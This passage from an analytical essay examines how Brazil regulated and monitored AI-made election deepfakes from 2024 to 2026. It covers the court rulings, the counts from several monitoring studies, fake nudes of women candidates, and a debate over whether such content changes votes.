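Senator Beto Faro pointed out at a Senado Federal hearing that some small municipalities have no radio or television coverage of their elections, so social media may be the only source of information. Aranha told the same hearing that no court could examine online content case by case, so platforms had to do the detecting, though she conceded that they would struggle with large volumes of audio and video. She also warned that the deepfake ban might not reach supporters outside the official campaigns. The ban's wording isn't limited to candidates, but the penalty that candidates fear most is no threat to an anonymous supporter.

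Once the TSE has ruled on a false claim about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts, local judges must apply that ruling to identical content, including copies edited to avoid detection. They can give a platform less than 24 hours to comply. This helps against a rumour about voting machines that circulates in many towns, but a fake of one mayor is a new case, so the local judge has no TSE ruling to apply.

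Benevenuto's tools would help here, but only in towns that somebody is checking. Public archives and monitors let journalists, rivals and researchers look for offences that a judge has no time to look for.

### The law since 2024

In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that the Marco Civil's protection for platforms was partly unconstitutional. A platform can now be liable for many kinds of illegal post if it ignores a user's complaint, and the court presumes liability for illegal content in paid advertisements and bot networks. Benevenuto raised a similar concern about advertising in 2018. A court order is still required for defamation and for personal messages on services such as WhatsApp. The justices left the TSE's election rules in force.

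Congress has moved more slowly. On the day of the 2024 Senate hearing, a committee was due to vote on bill 2,338 of 2023, a general law on AI introduced by the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco. Faro expected the law to come too late for that year's elections. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies took it up in 2025.

The TSE tightened its rules again for the October 2026 general election. It prohibited the circulation of AI-made material in the 72 hours before the polls open, according to Yuge (2026), in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*. Malicious deepfakes were already illegal, so the new ban mostly affects labelled content such as the AI jingle. It makes the last days simpler for judges and platforms, who no longer need to check the label, though they still have to recognise AI-made material.

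In June 2026 Floriano de Azevedo Marques, one of the court's justices, argued for preventive measures against deepfakes (Coutinho, 2026, *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*). On 3 August the court signed an agreement with the federal government's legal office on good practice for AI in the elections (TSE, 2026). Maffi (2026) wrote the same day, in *TSE define regras para uso de IA nas eleições*, that doubts remained over deepfakes in campaigns.

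The court addressed some of those doubts on 1 September, in a case about an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio for president. Their party had shown it at its convention. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that the justices voted four to three to refuse a rival coalition's urgent request to act against the video. They held that content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording. They also held, by five votes to two, that the ban applies only to electoral advertising. Azevedo Marques dissented on both points. Aranha, who had joined the court since her appearance in the Senate, was in the minority only on the first vote.

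Under the realism test, a cartoon character no longer counts as a deepfake, which removes the worst absurdity of the 2024 definition. The restriction to advertising is more worrying. It is narrower than the TSE's 2024 reading, which extended the deepfake ban to political content published outside the campaign period. It also lets a forger argue that a fake isn't electoral advertising. For example, a clip of a mayor's cloned voice insulting teachers contains no request for votes and no mention of an election, so a judge would first have to decide that it counts as electoral advertising.

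## Did the 2024 elections and what followed bear out the warnings?

Three monitoring projects looked for AI-made content in the 2024 municipal campaign and found scattered examples, not the flood many people had expected. The examples included most of what people had warned about, such as faked confessions and recordings that nobody could authenticate.

Apart from the chapter he co-wrote around 2025, Benevenuto has made no known statement about how the 2024 vote turned out or about the 2026 general election. That leaves his published views from 2018 to 2020 to compare with the results.

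### What the monitors counted

The largest count is in DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections*. The lab extended its earlier search of news reports, social media and public WhatsApp groups (290 this time) to cover 1 May to 27 October 2024. It found 78 items about local candidates that were confirmed or alleged to be synthetic.

Of these, 48 were videos, 17 were audio clips and 6 were images, and DFRLab could not determine the format of the other seven. Sixty-five targeted mayoral candidates. The largest group, 27 items, accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct, often through a supposed leak. One item from Ribeirão Pires, in São Paulo state, had what sounded like a candidate admitting that he had tampered with an opinion poll. Another ten items imitated journalists or news programmes. WhatsApp was the most common platform,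 with 25 cases.

The 78 cases came from 67 cities, about 1.2% of Brazil's municipalities, but fakes in other towns may never have reached the press. The count could also be too high, since it includes cases that were only alleged and the lab could not obtain the original material in about a fifth of cases.

Data Privacy Brasil and its partner Aláfia Lab, a research laboratory in Salvador, searched platforms, news reports and fact-checks from 16 August to 31 October. They concluded that the expected mass use of AI had not happened. Most cases were isolated and attracted little attention, and most of the false news in the campaign involved no AI. The fake with the most impact in the first round was a manipulated image that made little use of AI. Inexpensive methods still worked, as they had in the WhatsApp groups of 2018, so forgers had little reason to abandon them. City council candidates,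 who often have small budgets, used AI largely to make jingles.

The observatory also recorded an error by Google's chatbot, Gemini. Before the run-off in Belo Horizonte, it gave users the false information that Fuad Noman, one of the two remaining candidates, had already won in the first round. Google had promised to restrict the chatbot's answers about politics.

In the smallest study, *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, Santano looked for short AI-made videos on TikTok between 4 September and 28 October. She coordinates Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, which observes elections. Her team followed 975 accounts of candidates, influencers and media channels, searched for terms such as "deepfakes" together with "elections", and ran suspicious videos through a free detector called TrueMedia. The team found only 20 suspected cases. Most were jokes, and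 none had a broad impact.

Santano took this to confirm her hypothesis that people would use AI more for humour than for disinformation. She may be right, but twenty videos are weak evidence, and a search for "deepfakes" is more likely to turn up people who are open about using AI, such as comedians. Her team also gathered cases through a partnership with the observatory, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent evidence.

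She settled on TikTok after Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The shutdown came in August 2024, less than two months before the vote, and supports the case that Benevenuto and his co-authors later made for giving researchers access to platforms' data.

### What nobody measured

None of these projects had access to private WhatsApp chats. The 25 WhatsApp cases in DFRLab's count became known because a victim complained, a journalist wrote about the clip or somebody posted it in a public group. The count would miss a fake shared only among relatives and neighbours. Benevenuto believed in 2018 that false content spreads quickly from public groups into private chats, but the 2024 studies did not test this.

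The studies also can't show whether any fake changed votes. That would require knowing who had heard a recording and how those people would have voted without it. Asking voters afterwards wouldn't be enough, because the people most likely to have heard it are members of political groups, who already differ from other voters. Comparing towns that had a fake with towns that didn't would also be misleading if forgers prefer close races. The small impact described in the studies therefore means that few people seemed to see or discuss the content in public.

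### Fake nudes

The clearest harm in 2024 was to women. At least five candidates in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Bauru and Taubaté were targeted with fake nude or sexualised images. One was Tabata Amaral, who was running for mayor of São Paulo. One post on X with two such images of her had 2,200 likes and 138 shares when DFRLab looked at it. She took legal action, and weeks later she was targeted again, along with a rival candidate, Marina Helena.

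A fake nude can do harm even if nobody believes it, because the purpose may be just to humiliate. A study that measures how many voters were deceived will therefore tend to underestimate the harm. Benevenuto is not known to have predicted this use of AI before the vote.

The legal route was also unclear, because the ban on deepfakes does not cover still pictures. For her master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições*, Azevedo (2025) searched the published rulings of the regional electoral courts and did not find the fake-nude cases that newspapers had reported. Some of the women had gone to the police, and other cases may never have reached an appeal. Men were the alleged victims in 61 of the rulings she collected and women in 11, though this is partly because more men run for office.

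Several of the TikTok videos invented a romance between Amaral and another candidate, Pablo Marçal. Santano notes that the videos might count as harmless satire under the electoral court's advertising rules but could still break the criminal law on political violence against women.

### Recordings that nobody could settle

During the run-off in Fortaleza, an audio clip circulated on WhatsApp in which someone who sounded like the candidate André Fernandes worried about falling behind and talked of giving a lot of money to pastors and community leaders. Fernandes said the clip was a deepfake and accused his opponent of making it. The fact-checkers at Comprova asked experts to examine it. One found signs that the voice had been generated, edited or imitated, while another concluded that it was really his. Detection websites also gave conflicting results. When DFRLab published its study that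 November, Fernandes had offered no evidence that the clip was false.

A similar dispute arose in Palmas, where a candidate for mayor broadcast a recording on television in which his opponent, Janad Vacari, seemed to call an employee an idiot. She said the recording was a deepfake, and that case was also unresolved in November.

These two cases are better evidence about the warnings than the totals are. Either the recordings were fake and the forgers created a doubt that experts could not remove before the vote, or they were genuine and two politicians found a convenient excuse. Either possibility supports Benevenuto's 2018 point that false news leaves people feeling they can't believe anything.

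### How judges applied the ban

Azevedo searched for "deepfake" and "deep fake" in the rulings of every regional electoral court. She got 137 results, discarded 36 as irrelevant and analysed the remaining 101, all from the 2024 elections. The courts explicitly found a deepfake in 33 cases. In 6 more they found one in substance, and in 2 they upheld a lower judge's finding without using the word. In the other 60 (59%), they did not treat the content as a deepfake.

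This doesn't mean that 59% of the complaints were false, because eight of the 60 rulings never addressed the question and the most common reason among the rest was a lack of evidence. In a case about a video containing a town mayor's voice, the court in Pará held that it could not call the content manipulated without technical proof, unless the manipulation was crude enough to see. Courts in Bahia and Minas Gerais also wanted an expert examination, which the TSE's resolution does not require.

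Other judges excused fakes for being crude. The court in Ceará let a meme stand because voters would easily recognise it as a joke, and a judge in São Paulo refused to remove a picture of a candidate in a jail cell because it was obviously unreal. Both decisions are sensible on their own, but they allow crude fakes to escape as satire, and the demand for technical proof means that convincing fakes can escape too when evidence is lacking.

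According to Data Privacy Brasil, a judge in Teresina suspended a campaign broadcast because its AI-made music had no label. The court could act quickly because a missing label is easy to spot, even though the campaign had probably deceived nobody.

The courts also disagreed about similar videos. Several candidates used fake videos of well-known television presenters praising them. São Paulo's court ruled against one showing the news anchor William Bonner, reasoning that the ban protects voters however sophisticated the manipulation is. Bahia's court accepted that a video of the presenter Renata Vasconcellos was a deepfake but imposed no penalty, because it was a single jokey post that could not have affected the election much. The rulings differed partly because the procedures did. The Bahia case was an action for abuse, which can remove a politician from office, so the court wanted proof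 of serious harm.

The court decision most relevant to Benevenuto's work came from Paraná. A fake video posted in a WhatsApp group showed a candidate admitting that she feared a competitor. The court agreed that it was a deepfake, but cancelled a fine of 10,000 reais because the group was private and its 67 members made up only 2.79% of the town's voters. That implies the town had about 2,400 voters. In a town that small, 67 votes can easily decide who becomes mayor, and every member could have forwarded the video.

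The court said it would have taken a different view if there had been proof that the video went viral. Hardly anyone can prove this on an encrypted service. If other courts follow this reasoning, the ban will be weakest on the platform where DFRLab found the most cases.

The rulings support Benevenuto's 2020 complaint that electoral courts rely on candidates to report their rivals, since public prosecutors brought only 2 of the 101 cases. They give less support to his 2018 call for "severe laws" against false news. The penalties in the 2024 rule were severe enough, but complainants often couldn't prove what they alleged.

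### The rise in 2025

The number of AI-made fakes identified by the fact-checking agency Lupa roughly quadrupled after the municipal vote, from 39 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026).

Lupa chose which items to check, and fact-checkers may have looked harder for AI once it became a popular subject. But the increase came while the agency was checking fewer items overall. The 39 items were 4.6% of its checks in 2024 and the 159 were 25% in 2025, so its total fell from about 850 to 640.

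The content changed too. In 2024 most of it was used for scams, such as fake celebrity advertisements for fraudulent websites, and only a third had an ideological slant. In 2025 almost 45% did. That works out to about 13 political items in 2024, when the municipal elections were held, and 70 in 2025, when there were none, which makes it unlikely that 2024 was the peak.

### The general election of 2026

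The best evidence on the October 2026 election comes from VigIA, a Lupa project that tracked AI-made election posts. By the end of September it had recorded 920 posts, 554 of them deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Bezerra reported in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026) that the deepfakes dated from 16 August to 28 September.

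Deepfakes probably became much more common, but nobody can say by how much. The sevenfold difference between DFRLab's 78 and Lupa's 554 is not a reliable measure of the increase, because the two projects counted different things. DFRLab relied mostly on other people's reports of fakes in local races over six months, while Lupa's project logged posts about an election for president, governors and Congress, which draws far more national attention.

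The targets were also different. Caniato's *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* (2026) reports that President Lula and his challenger Flávio Bolsonaro attracted the most fakes. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) adds that forgers most often used AI to invent endorsements of a candidate, in deepfakes with millions of views. Faked confessions, the main worry in 2024, were apparently not the most common format.

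Only 371 of the 920 posts (40%) had a label, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). By 24 October, the day before the run-off, the total had reached 1,423 and the labelled share had risen to 46%, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). More than half of the roughly 500 posts added in the final weeks must therefore have had a label, unless people went back and labelled older ones.

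This largely bears out Benevenuto's concern, drawn from Facebook advertisements, that self-declaration misses anyone who chooses not to declare. It is less clear that the unlabelled posts were the deceptive ones, since some may have been obvious jokes. Portal iG's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) attributes a large share of the 920 posts to ordinary users, who cannot be punished with the loss of a candidacy.

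Lula won the run-off on 25 October. Capoccia (2026) reports in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* that Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to have the result annulled. False claims about the reliability of the vote had circulated, along with avatars of nonexistent analysts. Attacks on the voting system are an older problem in Brazil, which Benevenuto's 2022 agreement with the TSE was meant to address. No study has yet shown that AI-made content affected the result.

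### Does more AI content change more votes?

Felix Simon, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks people exaggerate AI's influence on elections. Braun (2026) interviewed him for BBC News Brasil two months before the vote, in *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado*. Simon's first argument is that every political message has to compete for people's limited free time. He estimates that after sleep, work and housework, they have about four hours a day left for entertainment and for other people.

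He also argues that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it. They have chosen a candidate and want something that confirms the choice. The internet already has more than enough material for them, so producing more has little effect. They don't need a realistic fake either, because they don't have to be convinced it is true.

The 2024 findings are consistent with this but are a poor test of it. *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* (2026), published in the newsletter The Brazilian Report before that year's vote, argues that the wave of AI expected in 2024 had only been postponed. It cites research by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university, which found that most AI-made content that gained traction in 2024 was satirical and easy to identify. Carla Rodrigues of Data Privacy Brasil told the newsletter that users could no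 longer easily detect AI. If voters recognized the 2024 fakes because they were crude, the findings are weak evidence about better ones.

That is a fair objection to relying on 2024, and the later counts support it on quantity. But it doesn't answer Simon's main argument. He accepts that people can make more misinformation but doubts that it would persuade anyone new, because better software doesn't give people more time for it or make loyal voters less loyal.

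Simon's argument fits a presidential race between Lula and a Bolsonaro, with most voters already decided, better than it fits a mayoral race. Party loyalty matters less in many small towns, although people there may know the mayor well enough not to believe a fake. Benevenuto's description of social networks in 2018 as weapons of mass manipulation is nearly the opposite of Simon's view, and the counts don't show who is right because they measure content, not votes. Simon's argument also covers only persuasion, not the harm to a woman who has to decide whether to run again after strangers have shared fake nudes of her.
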